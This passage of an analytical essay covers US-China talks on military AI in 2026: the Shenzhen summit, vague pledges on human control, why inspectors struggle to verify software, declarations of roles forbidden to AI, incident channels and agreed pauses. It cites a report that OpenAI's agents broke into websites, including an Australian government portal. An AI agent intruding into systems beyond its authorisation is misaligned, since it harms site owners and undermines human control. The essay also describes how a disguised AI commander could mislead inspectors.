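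The two governments used different names for their dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council confirming a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, and a negotiator who took the term literally could argue that the talks do not cover a battalion's planning software. It may also be harmless, since the rest of the wording is nearly identical.

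The announcement also left out when the channel would open, which kinds of incident would justify using it, and what information each side would share, according to the Greek business site InfoCom. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

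### What followed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected that in the dialogue the two governments would exchange ways to test advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way summit. The three declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The Greek outlet Newsbomb, which printed the full text, observes that the declaration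 does not mention AI.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent was more specific on CNBC, where he said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

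That promise would go further than the one made in Lima, because it covers conventional forces. But the only evidence for it is Bessent's account. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows the Chinese state news agency, reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions. Xi may have agreed to the more specific version in private, or Bessent may have read it into a general remark.

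The wording is also loose. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Bessent gave two versions in the same interview: that people would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover shooting down a drone near Taiwan, but the second might not.

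His phrase about launching an operation leaves a larger gap, because it doesn't cover decisions made after the launch. A general could approve a blockade, then let an AI commander choose every ship to stop and every shot to fire. Crises often escalate through such later decisions.

The two countries kept competing throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, and the Chinese government objected. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told the Global Times that Washington seems to want both countries to manage the risks while the United States keeps its lead. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Chinese experts call three-way nuclear negotiations unfair and unrealistic at this stage.

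### Why inspectors would struggle

Software is much harder for arms-control inspectors to check than missiles, which they can count because missiles are large, expensive and hard to hide in great numbers. A program that advises and one that commands can run on the same computers, use the same data and propose the same strikes. The difference might be one setting that controls whether an order waits for an officer's approval, and an operator could change it as soon as the inspectors left.

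Suppose inspectors visited a command post and its hosts wanted an AI commander to pass for AI staff:

| What the inspectors examine | AI staff | Disguised AI commander |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | A list of options and a button to approve one | The same |
| The record of orders | An officer's name beside each order | The same, filled in by the software |
| The time between proposal and order | Long enough for a person to read | The same, because the software adds a delay |
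| What happens when the officer leaves | Orders stop | Orders continue, unless the hosts have changed the setting for the visit |

Even an accurate record might show only that an officer approved 300 strikes in an hour, not whether the officer read the details of any of them. An inspector would have no rule for deciding whether an average of twelve seconds per strike was enough human attention.

A thorough inspection would also give away secrets. A foreign expert would need to examine a program's instructions, data and perhaps target lists to learn how it makes decisions. The same knowledge would help an enemy deceive or disable the program. Each government would be right to fear this, so neither is likely to allow the other to inspect its programs.

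Outsiders can sometimes tell from a military's behaviour that software is acting without human approval. If warships always responded to a new threat within two seconds, no person could have approved each response. A slow response would be inconclusive, because it might come from a person or from software that waits. Such evidence would also tend to appear in a crisis, when it is least useful.

### Declaring what AI may not do

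Even without inspections, each government could reduce risk by declaring which jobs it does not give to AI. The Lima statement already does this for the decision to use nuclear weapons. A longer declaration might add that software will not order an attack on the other side's early-warning satellites, or send ships into contested waters, unless an officer has approved that particular order.

Although a government could lie in a declaration, the document would give officials something definite to ask about after an incident, and give officers at home a rule to cite when a supplier or superior wanted to automate more. It would also address a danger seen in the RAND and CSIS games, where players reacted badly to a rival whose AI they didn't understand. But a government that hopes to deter its enemy by seeming unable to stop its own machines would not want to sign.

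Declarations need shared definitions, and the governments could work on these without revealing any software. Each could say whether a person controls a strike in the same hypothetical cases, such as when she approves a list of fifty targets at once, or when she can cancel the strike but doesn't have to approve it. If American officials said yes to the second case and Chinese officials said no, they would have found a misunderstanding before it caused harm.

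Liao, who argues for similar groundwork, told VOA there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. He also warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A list of forbidden roles wouldn't prevent that, because the AI would formally remain an adviser.

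### Making incident notification useful

The new channel would be most useful for events that could look like an attack but aren't one. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese military network during a crisis, Washington could tell Beijing that no official had ordered it. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for intentional escalation.

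In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two militaries' long-running talks about safety at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and each side gets something practical from them. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also favours a narrow scope and regular use outside emergencies, but would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

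That exclusion makes sense for a technical hotline but creates a problem for command AI. If a Chinese ship's software shot down an American drone by mistake, Washington would at first see it as a hostile act by the Chinese state. The officials who could explain the fault might be on a different line from those deciding whether to retaliate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learn, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

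A message alone is weak evidence of a malfunction, because a government that had attacked on purpose might claim one too. Suppose American officials think the shot was equally likely to be deliberate or a fault, and that Beijing would report a fault in 90% of real faults but also in 60% of deliberate attacks, to gain time. The message should then lower their estimate of a deliberate attack only from 50% to 40%. If Beijing also turned its ships around, which it would do in 90% of faults but only 10% of deliberate attacks, the estimate should fall to about 7%.

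### Agreed pauses

An agreed pause could provide that second, visible signal. The governments could decide in peacetime that after certain incidents near Taiwan, both would keep ships and aircraft a set distance apart for six hours while officials investigated. Each could check the other's compliance by radar and satellite. Neither would need to know whether a captain or a program had stopped the ships, so a pause would avoid most of the verification problem.

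Each country would still need a reliable way to stop its own software, even when jamming cut the link to headquarters. It could program its systems to hold their position if they lost contact, but an enemy could then freeze them by jamming. A pause could also favour whichever side was better prepared to move when the six hours ended. A government might even invent an incident to get a pause. The rules would therefore have to allow self-defence and probably limit how often either side could ask for a pause.

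A pause would do much less to ease Chinese fears about losing the ability to launch a second strike, because those fears concern what American AI could find before anyone fires. The two governments have not announced an agreed pause, a list of roles forbidden to AI or a definition of human involvement.
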